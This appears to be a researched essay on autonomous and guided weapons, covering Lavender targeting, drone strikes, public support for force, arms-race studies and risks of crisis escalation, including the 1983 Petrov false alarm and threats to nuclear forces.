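Automated guidance can also remove a safeguard, because a pilot who has lost the link to the drone can't break off the attack if someone walks into view. At 100 km an hour, a drone takes about 18 seconds to cover the last 500 metres, which is long enough for a bus to pull up. The danger grows with distance. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* (2026) warns that a drone flying 200 km on its own might develop an error and threaten civilians or friendly troops. In the same article, the military analyst Oleksii Hetman says the software compares camera images with stored examples but doesn't understand a situation as an operator does.

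Civilian casualties rose in 2026 as the new software spread, but the timing doesn't show that the software caused the rise. The hit rates are for Ukraine's drones, while Russia's drones caused most of the verified casualties. Nobody has published both hit rates and casualty figures for the same drones, so the evidence doesn't show whether automated guidance makes civilians safer.

### Lavender

Terminal guidance helps a weapon reach a target that someone has already chosen, whereas Lavender, an Israeli military system, reportedly helped choose targets. The journalist Yuval Abraham described Lavender in April 2024 in +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian publication, after interviewing six Israeli intelligence officers.

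According to the officers, Lavender rated people in Gaza by how closely their data resembled that of known militants, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspects. The army checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found the system was right about 90% of the time, and then approved it for wide use. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to make sure the target was a man.

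The officers also said that early in the war the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. It often attacked junior militants at home and preferred to use unguided bombs on them because guided ones were expensive.

The Israeli military denied much of this. It said it had no AI system that identified militants or predicted who was one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence. It also said analysts had to examine each target independently and that it did not carry out strikes when it expected excessive civilian harm. The officers were anonymous, and outsiders would need the military's target files and strike records to check either account.

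If the officers were right, Lavender's error rate was not the main danger to civilians. A 10% error rate is still serious, since it would mean about 3,700 wrong names on a list of 37,000. But in ten strikes on people marked as junior militants, an average of one target would be the wrong man, while the army could kill up to 150 bystanders under the lower of the two reported limits. The actual number would usually be lower, but an error-free Lavender would have spared only the one wrong man and would not have changed the limit.

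People ordered and carried out the strikes, so Lavender was not an autonomous weapon on either account. But an autonomous weapon that targeted people would also need a way to decide who was a fighter, and a person might not spend even 20 seconds checking its decision. Lavender also shows the problem with counting deaths per target, because an army that trusted its list would record each wrongly marked man it killed as a dead militant.

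### Where guidance helped

Guidance seems to have protected civilians in parts of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Human Rights Watch found in *Off Target* (2003) that air strikes on fixed targets chosen in advance apparently caused few civilian casualties. Cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area, killed or injured at least hundreds of civilians, and ground forces were responsible for most of that harm. The comparison is imperfect because planners had time to study their targets, while ground forces were often returning fire. Even so, the difference between one guided bomb and hundreds of scattered ones probably played some part.

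The same investigation looked at 50 air strikes on Iraqi leaders. American forces used guided weapons for these too, but they often located the leaders through their satellite phones, which gave a position only to within about 100 metres, so an accurate bomb could still hit the wrong building. The strikes killed none of the intended leaders and killed or injured dozens of civilians.

Two American drone strikes in Kabul differed in a similar way. On 29 August 2021, a drone fired a missile at the car of Zemari Ahmadi, an aid worker whom the Americans had followed for about eight hours and mistaken for a terrorist. The Pentagon later admitted that the strike killed ten civilians, including seven children. On 31 July 2022, another drone killed Ayman al-Zawahiri, the leader of al-Qaeda, on the balcony of the house where he lived with his family. President Biden said there were no civilian casualties.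 Both strikes were accurate, but the Americans had spent months studying the house and its occupants before the second one.

The Zawahiri strike is probably the best case for selective weapons, because a less precise weapon would very likely have killed his family. Sparing them also required a government that didn't want to kill them and was willing to wait. The NATO-led force in Afghanistan likewise reduced civilian casualties after Bala Balouk largely by changing when and how its troops used the weapons they already had.

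Orders may also have made a difference in Kherson, where the drones had not become any more selective. In October 2026 there was a temporary local ceasefire around Oleshky, on the Russian-held side of the river. The UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine documented no civilian casualties from attacks in the Kherson region while it lasted. Over the whole month, 6 civilians died in the region and 105 were injured, fewer than in previous months, and the mission says the ceasefire may partly explain the drop.

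Mines, which the ICRC counts as crude autonomous weapons, continued to cause civilian casualties in the region during the ceasefire because nobody can stop them remotely. Operators could stop a more advanced weapon remotely, but only if jamming had not cut its communications link.

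## Whether states use force more readily when their own soldiers are safe

Governments that expect to lose fewer of their own soldiers may face less opposition at home and so go to war more often, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues predict. Such governments may also keep fighting for longer. Almost all the evidence comes from remotely controlled drones and crewed aircraft, which, like autonomous weapons, expose a country's own people to little or no danger.

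Political scientists have argued since the Vietnam War about how much casualties matter to voters. John Mueller found that American support for the wars in Korea and Vietnam fell as casualties rose, sharply at first and then more slowly. People also often cite Somalia, because the United States decided to withdraw after 18 of its soldiers died in one battle in 1993. But James Burk found that support for that mission had dropped before the battle, according to *Drones and Support for the Use of Force* (Walsh and Schulzke, 2018). Other researchers found that Americans will accept losses if they expect to win and think the war is justified.

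Leaders' beliefs about voters may matter more than voters' actual views. Walsh and Schulzke describe evidence that American politicians and generals underestimate the public's tolerance for casualties. That mistaken belief can still keep a government out of a war, so weapons that keep soldiers safer could make force easier to use even if fewer military casualties would make little difference to voters.

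### Libya in 2011

In March 2011 the United States and its allies began bombing the forces of Muammar Gaddafi, who American officials thought was about to massacre civilians in Libya's civil war. Under the War Powers Resolution of 1973, a president must withdraw American forces from "hostilities" after 60 days, with up to 30 more to get them out safely, unless Congress authorises them to stay. Congress hadn't authorised this operation, and the 60 days ran out in May. NATO had taken command by then, but American aircraft were still refuelling allied planes, gathering intelligence and carrying out some strikes, including by Predator drone.

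President Obama's administration argued that the time limit didn't apply because these operations were not "hostilities" under the law. Harold Koh, the State Department's legal adviser, defended this view before the Senate Foreign Relations Committee in June. He said the mission was limited, American forces were in little danger, the conflict was unlikely to escalate and the United States was using only modest force. The House of Representatives refused to authorise the operation, but on the same day it voted down a bill to restrict its funding. NATO kept bombing until October, when rebels killed Gaddafi.

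Koh could hardly have made this argument if Libyan forces had been regularly shooting down American pilots, so Libya is good evidence that safety can weaken a legal limit on how long a president may fight. It is weaker evidence that safety makes a president start fighting, because Obama also had a UN Security Council resolution and allies who wanted to act, and he had sent the aircraft two months before anyone needed to argue about the meaning of "hostilities". Many of the aircraft had crews. One American jet crashed in March after a malfunction, and both crew members survived. Libya's air defences were weak enough that crewed aircraft could already do most of what the administration wanted at acceptable risk.

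### Asking people about drones

In *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2015), the political scientists James Igoe Walsh and Marcus Schulzke tested whether Americans are more willing to support an attack when no American can die in it. They recruited over 3,000 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small jobs, and had each person read one of 12 invented news stories about an American attack in Yemen. The attackers were drones, crewed aircraft or ground troops. Their purpose was to fight terrorists, to punish a state that threatened oil shipments, to stop mass killings or to prevent rebels from overthrowing a government. About 300 people read each story and then said how strongly they approved of the attack.

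For all four purposes, people supported drone strikes more than attacks by ground troops. The difference was small, about the same size as the gap in support between men and women, and the average answer to every story fell between "somewhat approve" and "somewhat disapprove". Walsh and Schulzke concluded that drones could tip the balance when the public is almost evenly divided, but that unpopular wars would probably stay unpopular.

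For their 2018 book, they repeated the counterterrorism part of the experiment with a representative sample of 1,000 American adults and 1,202 people from Mechanical Turk. In the representative sample, after adjusting for age, party and other differences, the odds of giving the attack the fullest support were 28% lower among people who read about ground troops than among those who read about drones. In the Mechanical Turk sample, they were 35 to 37% lower. The share of people giving full support differs by less than the odds do. If half of those who read about drones gave full support, odds 28% lower would mean that about 42% of those who read about ground troops did.

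Neither sample in the book showed a significant difference between drones and crewed aircraft. In the stories, the militants probably couldn't shoot the aircraft down, and Walsh and Schulzke suggest that Americans are used to thinking of air war as safe because their air force has lost very few pilots in recent conflicts. So the important difference is whether soldiers are sent in on the ground. Taking the pilot out of the plane adds little, at least while the enemy can't hit planes.

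Even the small preference for drones over ground troops may not be due to safety, because participants can draw other conclusions from the choice of weapon. If the president sends drones, for example, they may suppose that the area is unusually dangerous for soldiers. *The Costs of Conflict and Support for the Use of Force* (2020), which Walsh co-wrote, addressed this in three more experiments that led participants to believe the weather had determined whether the attack would use drones or troops. Support was then no higher for drones. By contrast, *Prone to Drone*, a doctoral dissertation, found in a series of experiments that people saw drones as less risky than ground forces and that this raised their support for force.

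Surveys in Italy, Poland and Germany also found that people preferred drone strikes to traditional military operations, but telling them that drones protect soldiers made no significant difference. Together, the experiments suggest that soldiers' safety has at most a modest effect on public opinion, and possibly none.

People care about more than their own army's losses. In 2014, during the debate over how to fight the Islamic State, almost as many Americans favoured sending military advisers to Iraq as favoured air strikes, although the advisers might end up close to the fighting. Walsh and Schulzke also report that in Walsh's earlier research, expected civilian deaths affected attitudes to drone strikes more than expected military deaths did. Sparing civilians might therefore make an attack more popular. This didn't happen in the 2018 experiments, in which people expected drones to kill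 about as many civilians as ground troops would. A government with good evidence that its weapons were selective might change that expectation.

These experiments describe an attack that a government has already planned and announced, so they can't show whether a president would have planned it without drones, or whether voters would have noticed a campaign of small strikes that never made the news. The United States has used armed drones in Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and several other countries since 2002. Without drones, it might have sent crewed aircraft or soldiers on fewer missions there, but opinion surveys can't measure how many fewer.

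### Whether countries with drones start more fights

Comparing countries' use of force before and after they acquire armed drones would be a more direct test, but there is much less research of this kind than on public opinion. Suppose a government decides to retake a disputed valley, then buys drones in January and attacks in June. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the drones would look like the cause of the attack, even though the government had decided to attack before buying them.

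Researchers could compare a country that bought drones with countries that had similar rivals and disputes but no drones. They would learn more from cases where a country got its drones early or late for reasons unrelated to its plans, such as a supplier's refusal to sell. Even then, they would have to decide what counts as an extra dispute. Sending a drone across a border counts if the government would otherwise have sent nothing, but not if the drone replaced a crewed plane.

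Losing a drone may also be less likely to lead to a war than losing a crew. The political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg ran two versions of a crisis wargame, one in which the enemy shot down a crewed aircraft and one in which it shot down a drone. Players who lost a drone responded more mildly, and survey experiments with military officers supported the result. Wargame players know that nobody will really die, but something similar seems to have happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a retaliatory strike at the last moment. He said it would have made a big difference if someone had been on board.

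Lin-Greenberg's games cover what happens after a government has sent its aircraft, not how often it would send them, so both he and the critics could be right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government flies ten crewed missions a year near a rival and loses one aircraft, and that half of such losses lead to fighting. If it switches to drones, flies fifty missions and loses five, but only one loss in ten leads to fighting, the expected number of fights stays the same. Drones would make fighting less likely if it flew fewer than fifty missions and more likely if it flew more. Nuclear powers are a separate matter, because a single failure between them could be catastrophic.

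### Violence that moves elsewhere

In *Blood and robots* (2019), Erik Gartzke, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, argues that conflict will become more frequent as machines make it cheaper, but also less decisive. He thinks machines won't take people out of the fighting, and that the side without them will turn to killing civilians.

Gartzke argues that countries fight partly because they disagree about who would win and who would give up first, and they find out by fighting. A government that keeps sending soldiers despite heavy losses shows that it cares a great deal about the outcome. Sending only machines shows much less commitment, so the enemy may suspect that the government would give up if its people started to die. The enemy can't kill soldiers who aren't there, and the other side will replace any robot it destroys, so it might attack civilians instead,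 with bombs or terrorism. Gartzke points to Somalia, where a militia that could never have defeated the American army killed 18 of its soldiers and so persuaded President Clinton to withdraw.

A war between two robot armies would not necessarily end when one was destroyed. The losing government could refuse to make concessions and instead build more robots. The winner would then be tempted to attack the loser's factories and eventually its people. Gartzke compares this with the Second World War, when Britain and the United States hoped that bombers would spare them the losses of trench warfare. Bomber crews could rarely hit military targets, and the two countries ended up bombing cities.

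Gartzke supports this theory with historical examples but no systematic data. The bombing of cities is an awkward example, because much of it happened because bombers aimed badly, and selective weapons would aim better. His point that the loser has to agree to stop is stronger, and better aim doesn't affect it. But a weak country can't easily attack civilians thousands of kilometres away, so it may have to give in. Gartzke accepts this, and expects that some wars won't happen because the weaker side can see it has no chance against the machines.

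If Gartzke is right, counting only the civilians killed by an army's own machines would miss those its enemy killed because there were few or no soldiers to attack. The enemy would be to blame for those deaths, but they should still be included when comparing a world with the machines to one without.

### Moyn on humane war

Samuel Moyn, a historian and law professor at Yale, thinks that making a war less cruel can make it easier to continue. In *Humane* (2021), he argues that Americans after 2001 put so much effort into making the war on terror lawful and decent that they stopped asking whether it should go on. Lawyers fought torture and defended prisoners' rights. The Obama administration gave up the worst practices, withdrew many ground troops and relied more on drones and special forces. In Moyn's view, this made a war without a clear end acceptable to people who might otherwise have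 opposed it. He thinks reformers should have kept opposing the war itself, though he doesn't want wars to be crueller.

Moyn's argument challenges Arkin more directly than the argument about soldiers' safety does. A remotely controlled bomber that flattens whole districts protects its pilots as well as a drone that spares civilians, so safety alone would make both politically attractive. Moyn is concerned about the drone because, if he is right, the reduction in civilian deaths that defenders of autonomous weapons most want could itself help a war to continue.

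Moyn criticized the human rights lawyer Michael Ratner, who had challenged the detention of prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. Ratner's former colleagues replied angrily that he had opposed the wars too, and that defending prisoners hadn't prolonged them. A lawyer can't reasonably ask an imprisoned client to wait for the peace movement to succeed. Other critics have pointed out that the drone war was never as humane as officials claimed, since American forces killed many civilians without acknowledging it. This objection is less damaging to Moyn's argument, because even a false impression of a clean war can reassure people.

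The main weakness in Moyn's argument is that he can't easily separate the effect of more humane fighting from the other things that kept the war going. Few Americans were dying by the later years, there was no conscription, and most voters were thinking about other things. The United States also fought in Vietnam for years with great cruelty, so brutality doesn't reliably end wars. Walsh found that people who expected more civilian deaths were less willing to back a strike, which gives Moyn some support. But approval of a single strike is weak evidence about whether a more humane war lasts ten years longer.

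### When more intervention might be good

Zack Beauchamp, a journalist, and Julian Savulescu, a philosopher, argued in a 2013 book chapter that a lower threshold for using force could be a benefit. Governments sometimes stand by during mass killings because they won't risk their own soldiers for strangers. In 1994, for example, only months after the battle in Somalia, the United States did not intervene to stop the genocide in Rwanda. NATO intervened in Kosovo in 1999, but without ground troops, hoping to lose nobody. Beauchamp and Savulescu argued that governments would be more willing to rescue people if they could send remotely controlled machines instead of risking soldiers.

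Fewer wars can't be the only aim. Someone who would have supported sending troops to Rwanda has to accept that a lower threshold for using force can save lives. A lower threshold is good if most of the wars that governments now narrowly decide against are rescues, and bad if most are needless attacks on weak neighbours. In the 2015 experiments, people were most willing to support force against terrorists, whatever the weapon. This suggests that a democracy with weapons that keep its soldiers safe would use them mainly against people it sees as a threat, and less often to rescue strangers.

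The same experiments provide some evidence against Beauchamp and Savulescu. When the purpose was to stop mass killings, people supported crewed aircraft more than drones. Walsh and Schulzke found this surprising and couldn't explain it. They did not treat it as a refutation, because drones were still more popular than ground troops and other countries might respond differently.

Rescuing people also takes more than destroying the forces that threaten them, and weapons that let states begin a rescue with less risk to their soldiers don't necessarily make them willing to finish it. Libya was close to what Beauchamp and Savulescu had in mind, because governments that would not have sent an army were willing to bomb Gaddafi's forces, and they may have prevented a massacre in Benghazi. But they weren't willing to send troops to keep order afterwards, and within a few years Libya was in another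 civil war.

### What autonomy adds to remote control

Remote control already keeps drone pilots safe, so autonomy can't protect them any further, as Walsh and Schulzke point out. Koh's argument about hostilities didn't depend on autonomous weapons. A ban on autonomous weapons that allowed remotely controlled drones would leave a president about as free to bomb a weak country as Obama was in 2011.

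Autonomy matters more in a war against a well-armed enemy that can jam radio links. Crewed aircraft would be in real danger in such a war, so replacing them would save many more pilots than it did over Libya. But Walsh and Schulzke note that the drones of the 2010s were easier to shoot down than crewed aircraft and were poorly suited to wars between states.

Autonomous weapons could also greatly change the use of ground forces. People in the surveys were least willing to send ground troops, and aircraft can't replace most of them. Gartzke expects automated ground forces to make occupation cheaper, because controlling a hostile population takes a great many people. Remote control would keep those people safe but wouldn't greatly reduce their number. An army running 10,000 patrol robots day and night would need 30,000 operators on eight-hour shifts if each robot needed its own operator, but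 1,500 if one person could supervise 20 autonomous robots.

If robots could occupy a foreign city, a government could control it without risking an army or paying for tens of thousands of operators. Nobody has yet occupied a country with robots, and human supervisors might have to step in so often that the saving on operators disappeared. The robots would also be working among civilians, where machines have the most trouble identifying fighters.

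## Whether competition in autonomous weapons raises the risk of great-power war

Critics of autonomous weapons most fear a war between great powers, because it could kill far more people than these weapons would save in smaller wars. No great powers have fought each other with autonomous weapons on a large scale, so researchers have no record to study. They have instead counted how often earlier arms races ended in war, and have tried to work out how autonomous weapons could turn a crisis into a war.

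### How often arms races ended in war

Scharre's definition of an arms race came from Michael Wallace, whose famous study *Arms Races and Escalation* (1979) examined 99 serious disputes between major powers. Wallace smoothed out each country's military spending over time, worked out how fast it was growing before the dispute, and multiplied the two countries' growth rates to get an arms-race score. Of the 28 disputes that followed an arms race, 23 became wars, compared with only 3 of the other 71.

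Wallace found that 82% of disputes preceded by an arms race escalated to war, against 4% of other disputes, and other political scientists found this hard to believe. He scored arms races by multiplying the two countries' growth rates in military spending. If one country's spending grows by 30% and its rival's by 4%, the score is 120, which is higher than the 100 for two countries that both grow by 10%, so a build-up on one side can count as an arms race. Most of the wars he counted were also parts of the two world wars, which he had divided into separate cases for different pairs of countries. The Soviet attack on Japan in 1945 counted as its own case, although both countries had already been fighting other enemies for years.

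Diehl (1983), in a reply also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, changed the coding and the score, applied them to serious disputes among major powers between 1816 and 1970, and no longer found the link. Only 25% of the disputes that followed a build-up on both sides became wars, and almost 77% of the wars followed periods without such a build-up. Allowing for differences between the centuries and for one-sided build-ups didn't restore the link.

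Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle the argument by rerunning the tests with different measures of an arms race and different lists of disputes. She found a link between arms races and war whichever she used, and leaving out the controversial cases from the world wars made little difference. In one count using Diehl's measure, 14 of 53 disputes after an arms race became wars (26%), compared with 17 of 204 without one (8%). She also found that many of the races that Wallace and Diehl had recorded as ending peacefully were between countries that went to war with each other within five years, as a result of a later dispute.

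These figures are much less dramatic than Wallace's but more believable, because they don't depend on one way of counting. Disputes that followed an arms race were about three times as likely to become wars as other disputes, but almost three-quarters of them still ended without war. More than half of the wars (17 of 31) had no arms race before them.

All three researchers started from lists of disputes, which leave out any dispute that an arms race prevented. Suppose arms races deterred nine disputes out of ten. The lists would include only the tenth, which would probably be unusually bitter and make arms races look dangerous. To avoid this problem, *Taking Arms Against a Sea of Troubles* (Gibler, Rider and Hutchison, 2005) first identified arms races between rival states from 1816 to 1993, then examined what followed. Arms races still made both disputes and wars more likely, and there was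 no sign that they deterred anyone.

### Spirals and deterrence

Governments buy drones and other weapons because they expect a war. A quarrel over a province can lead two countries to order tanks and later to fight, without the tanks causing the war. Crescenzi and Diehl (1998), in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, answered Sample by asking for tests that could show whether the link between arms races and war was direct, indirect or spurious.

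Gibler and colleagues partly did this by comparing rivals only with other rivals and using a statistical model that separates the start of a dispute from its escalation to war. But rivals can grow more hostile from one year to the next, and a government knows things about its own plans that no dataset records. Nioutsikos, who divides the history of each pair of states into periods of rivalry and military build-up, writes that the debate "seems to have reached a stalemate". Wallace concluded that arms races were at the very least an early warning of war, but said only that they "may well" play a central role in causing it. If they were only a warning, stopping a race would not prevent war.

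People who think arms races cause wars usually describe a spiral in which each country takes the other's new weapons as proof that it was right to be afraid, which worsens the security dilemma. After some years, politicians who want to compromise look naive, and both governments may decide that war is coming anyway and that they should fight it when conditions favor them.

On the deterrence view, weapons prevent wars by making an attack hopeless, and the danger comes from arming too little. A writer in War on the Rocks, an online magazine about defence, argues that every war that followed a build-up happened because the country under attack was weak, and that American caution now would tempt China to seize Taiwan. The claim about every war is hard to test, because the victim of an attack nearly always looks too weak in hindsight. It also leaves out countries that attack because their enemy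 is getting stronger. German leaders accepted war in 1914 partly because they feared that within about three years Russia's rearmament would make it too strong to fight.

Both views can be right about different rivals. More weapons may deter a government seeking an easy conquest and provoke one that is mainly frightened. The effect also depends on what the weapons can do, which is why short-range drones on Taiwan's beaches are easier to justify than most other autonomous weapons.

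The historical counts are only a rough guide. They measure military spending, which a race in cheap weapons might barely change. Many of the races also took place before nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union later raced for decades without going to war with each other, perhaps because both knew that a nuclear war could destroy them. So if autonomous weapons make great-power war more likely, the main reason would probably be their effect on crises, much more than the money governments spend on them.

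### Reaction at machine speed

In *The Risks of Autonomous Weapons Systems for Crisis Stability and Conflict Escalation* (2020), Burgess Laird, a researcher at the American defence think tank RAND, explains how fast weapons could start a war even if they never malfunctioned. Suppose the United States moves swarms of autonomous weapons close to Russian forces during a crisis. Russian generals know the swarms could do great damage within minutes, before their president has met his advisers. If they wait and are attacked, they will have to fight with whatever is left, so they have a reason to attack first. American commanders can work this out too, which gives them a reason to attack even sooner. Once fighting has begun, a side losing rapidly to such weapons has a similar reason to escalate, possibly to nuclear weapons.

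Laird also fears that the fighting would move too fast for diplomacy. Kennedy and Khrushchev had about six days to exchange letters over Cuba in October 1962, but a battle between machines could be over before either side had drafted a letter. Acting faster than the enemy can decide gives commanders an advantage, as it did against Iraq and Serbia, but against a nuclear power it could also leave the enemy's leaders no time to decide to stop.

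The pressure to strike first would depend on how much a first strike could achieve. An autonomous swarm that wipes out an opposing brigade leaves the rest of a large army intact, and a government that knows this can risk waiting. The pressure is greatest where a few minutes could decide the whole war, as they might in a battle between two fleets or an attack on a country's nuclear forces.

Michael Horowitz's *When Speed Kills* (2019), an article on how autonomous weapons would affect deterrence and stability, also treats speed as a main concern, along with the loss of human control over battlefield decisions. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, describes how a nuclear power that feared a very fast defeat might respond. It could adopt *launch on warning*, which means firing its missiles when its sensors report an attack, before anything has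 landed. It could also *pre-delegate*, giving commanders permission in advance to use nuclear weapons if they lose contact with the capital. Both policies make it harder for an enemy to win by surprise, but they also raise the risk of starting a nuclear war by mistake.

But Horowitz also gives a reason to doubt that faster conventional war would change much. Nuclear powers have always planned for losing a conventional war, often quickly and under great stress, because that is when they would be most likely to use nuclear weapons. An enemy with autonomous weapons would bring about that situation sooner, but they already plan for it.

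### What happened in RAND's wargame

Laird contributed to a larger study, *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), in which Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND used a wargame to explore how autonomous systems might affect a conventional conflict. The players could choose how much autonomy to give their machines, and they gave them more to show resolve and commitment. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to unintended escalation.

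It makes sense that players would do this, because a machine ordered to fire on anything that comes close is a convincing threat when its owner may not be able to stop it in time. For the same reason, it may start a fight that its owner doesn't want. The threat also works only if the enemy knows about it. Altmann and Sauer point out that autonomy may be no more than a ticked box on a screen, so a government would have to announce the setting and hope that its rival believed it. If the rival thought the government was bluffing and sailed closer, the machines would fire.

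The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter better than uncrewed ones, perhaps because an attack on them would kill people, which their government would find much harder to ignore. That matters less for drones in the Taiwan Strait, which are supposed to deter China by sinking its ships, but it matters a lot for a country that protects an ally by stationing soldiers there and then replaces them with robots. Yet the game also suggested that others may not see such a replacement as a weaker commitment.

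One wargame can show that people might escalate in this way, but it is very weak evidence of how often they would. Other players might have chosen more cautious settings. The designers also had to decide beforehand how the machines would behave, so the finding about speed depends partly on their assumptions. RAND called the study exploratory and recommended games with other scenarios.

Lin-Greenberg's players, by contrast, responded more mildly to losing a drone than to losing a crew. The two results are compatible because they concern different moments. People may well stay calm after losing a machine, but their calm doesn't help if the machines on both sides keep shooting before anyone has had time to think. Whether that happens depends on how soon humans regain control.

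### Signals that machines misread

In a crisis, governments signal their intentions to each other by moving their forces. Suppose an admiral pulls two destroyers back to show that he is ready to talk. The enemy's drones, which are programmed to seek every tactical advantage, detect a gap in his defences and move into it. The admiral concludes that the enemy has rejected his offer, although no human on the other side has noticed it. Laird expects such misreadings in the other direction too. A machine might classify a show of strength meant only to demonstrate resolve as the start of an attack.

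The researchers who ran the RAND game also expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. AI systems have become much better at interpreting ambiguous messages since 2020, so that expectation is less obviously right than it was then. But a cheap drone doesn't carry the best available AI, and it may be out of contact with any computer that runs it.

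A simpler answer is to program the drones to stay behind a line on the map. They would probably stay behind it more reliably than excited young officers would, and the admiral's gap would stay empty. But a commander who draws such a line gives up part of the advantage he bought the drones for. The danger is therefore greatest when he thinks he can't give up that advantage, or when he changes his mind after jamming has cut off contact with the drones.

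### Accidents that look like attacks

An accident can start a war only if the other side mistakes it for an attack or chooses to respond as if it were one. When a crewed warship fires by mistake, its government can investigate the captain and punish him publicly. A software error is harder to prove. Horowitz notes that governments would find it difficult to signal that something was an accident. The most convincing evidence would often be the program itself, which no armed force would want to show its enemy during a crisis.

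The rules that help crewed ships and aircraft avoid each other don't help much with uncrewed craft. Tom Shugart, a retired submarine commander at CNAS, ran a wargame on uncrewed craft and concluded that many existing rules are inadequate or don't apply to them. According to Breaking Defense, some agreements require precautions that an uncrewed vessel can't take, such as keeping lookouts on duty around the clock, and others cover only crewed ships and aircraft. If a drone boat cuts across a destroyer's bow, the destroyer's captain may have no agreed standard for judging whether the move was a threat or just poor navigation.

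Accidents are probably most likely when armed forces are enthusiastic enough about a technology to put it into service but it still has serious faults. Horowitz thinks they tend to trust a new technology too much at first. After some failures they trust it too little, even though it is improving, and only later do their expectations match what it can do. Competition could raise the risk of accidents by bringing systems into service earlier, when they are less reliable and armed forces still trust them too much.

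On the other hand, as Horowitz points out, "militaries want their systems to work". He was a senior Pentagon official responsible for policy on emerging capabilities from 2022 to 2024, so he knows how cautious the American military can be about untested AI. He may be less able to judge how the Russian or Chinese armed forces would behave if they thought they were falling behind.

### The false alarm of 1983

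In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system called Oko gave a false alarm of an American nuclear attack, caused by sunlight on clouds. The officer on watch, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned. He wasn't certain, but the screen showed only five missiles, and he thought a real American attack would involve far more.

Petrov used knowledge that wasn't built into Oko. Engineers could have programmed the system to treat very small attacks as doubtful, but they would have had to think of that in advance, while Petrov could think of it during the alarm. Horowitz writes that nuclear war could easily have resulted if Petrov had trusted the machine. That may be a little too strong, because Petrov couldn't launch anything himself and his superiors might have had doubts too. But they would have had only minutes to decide, at a time when Soviet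 leaders were already very suspicious of the United States.

A human check protects people only if the human is willing to disbelieve the machine. Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people monitored events with or without an automated aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect, and the people who had it did worse. They missed events it failed to point out and followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other instruments that were never wrong. An officer whose warning system has been right for ten years might likewise relay a false alarm without hesitating.

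Engineers would have to train a warning system that used modern AI on simulated attacks, because there have been no real nuclear missile attacks to learn from. The system might do well on everything they had imagined and still fail on something as simple as an odd reflection.

Oko was not an autonomous weapon, because it attacked nothing. Its failure is a strong reason to keep people in charge of nuclear launches, but a government could do that and still let a drone choose which landing craft to sink. Autonomous weapons could still indirectly make a false alarm more dangerous. If swarms near the border made a surprise attack seem more likely, an officer in Petrov's position would have less time to check a warning and more reason to believe it.

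### Threats to nuclear forces

*Counterforce* means attacking an enemy's nuclear weapons or the equipment needed to use them. A country can do this with conventional explosives, and its attacks can also be mistaken for counterforce when they have another purpose. Laird imagines a war in the Baltic region around 2030 in which Russian forces have invaded and NATO sends autonomous swarms against air defences and command posts in Kaliningrad, a piece of Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. NATO only wants to drive the invaders out. But Russia's nuclear forces also rely on its air-defence and command networks, so Moscow might believe that NATO was preparing to disarm it. Russia would then have a reason to use its nuclear weapons while it still could.

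This is a more believable danger than a deliberate attempt to destroy a great power's whole arsenal. It requires only that the two kinds of forces share equipment and that Russian leaders assume the worst, even if the swarms couldn't destroy the arsenal and NATO didn't want to. But cruise missiles and crewed bombers could hit the same command posts and cause the same fear. Laird himself notes that Russia already sees American precision weapons this way. Autonomous swarms would worsen an existing problem, and might worsen it a lot if they could get through defences that stop other weapons.

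Deliberately disarming a nuclear rival would be much harder. Russia and China keep some of their nuclear missiles on large trucks. Horowitz points out that an attacker who finds a truck still has to send its position to a weapon, which then has to get there. If that takes 15 minutes, a truck driving at 40 km an hour could be 10 km away. The delay matters less for an autonomous drone circling overhead, because it can attack the truck as well as find it. But every drone in the attack would have to stay in the air over hostile territory without being noticed.

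The attacker also needs to succeed almost everywhere at once. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a country has 50 mobile launchers and that the drones have an independent 95% chance of destroying each one. The drones would have about an 8% chance of destroying all 50, and on average two or three launchers would survive. Few presidents would start a war on those odds if each surviving missile could destroy a city. The defender might still be frightened by the same numbers, because its enemy's missile defences might be able to shoot down two or three missiles but not 50.

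Submarines are even harder to find. Sensors in narrow waters, such as the gap between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect one passing, and AI could help pick it out from the noise. But underwater drones are small, have little power and can't easily communicate. Horowitz thinks monitoring even British and Chinese submarines, which have to pass through known bottlenecks, would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics would have to improve as well as AI. He adds that the risk will be greater if all of these improve faster than most experts expect.

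### Why confident countries automate less

Horowitz argues that some nuclear powers have more to gain from risky automation than others. A country that is sure it could retaliate after a first strike can rely on slow, human procedures. It doesn't need to act on a warning that might be false, because it will still have missiles left if the warning turns out to be real. A country that fears losing everything in the first few minutes may prefer a fast system, even one that sometimes makes mistakes, because a more reliable system might not respond in time.

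The Soviet Union seems to have reasoned in roughly this way when it built Perimeter, a system for retaliating even if a first strike killed its leaders. According to most accounts, if Perimeter detected a nuclear attack and got no answer from the General Staff, it would give local commanders the authority to launch and send up rockets that broadcast the launch order. Historians disagree about exactly how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

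More recent examples also fit the argument. The United States, which has reason to trust its second-strike capability, declared in 2022 that it would keep a human in the loop for all actions critical to the president's decisions on using nuclear weapons. It also decided against an uncrewed version of its B-21 bomber. Russia has weaker conventional forces and has shown more interest in uncrewed nuclear weapons, including Poseidon, a giant torpedo that in theory could wait near an enemy's coast for years. By the same reasoning, Horowitz expects North Korea and perhaps Pakistan to find automation more tempting than the United States does.

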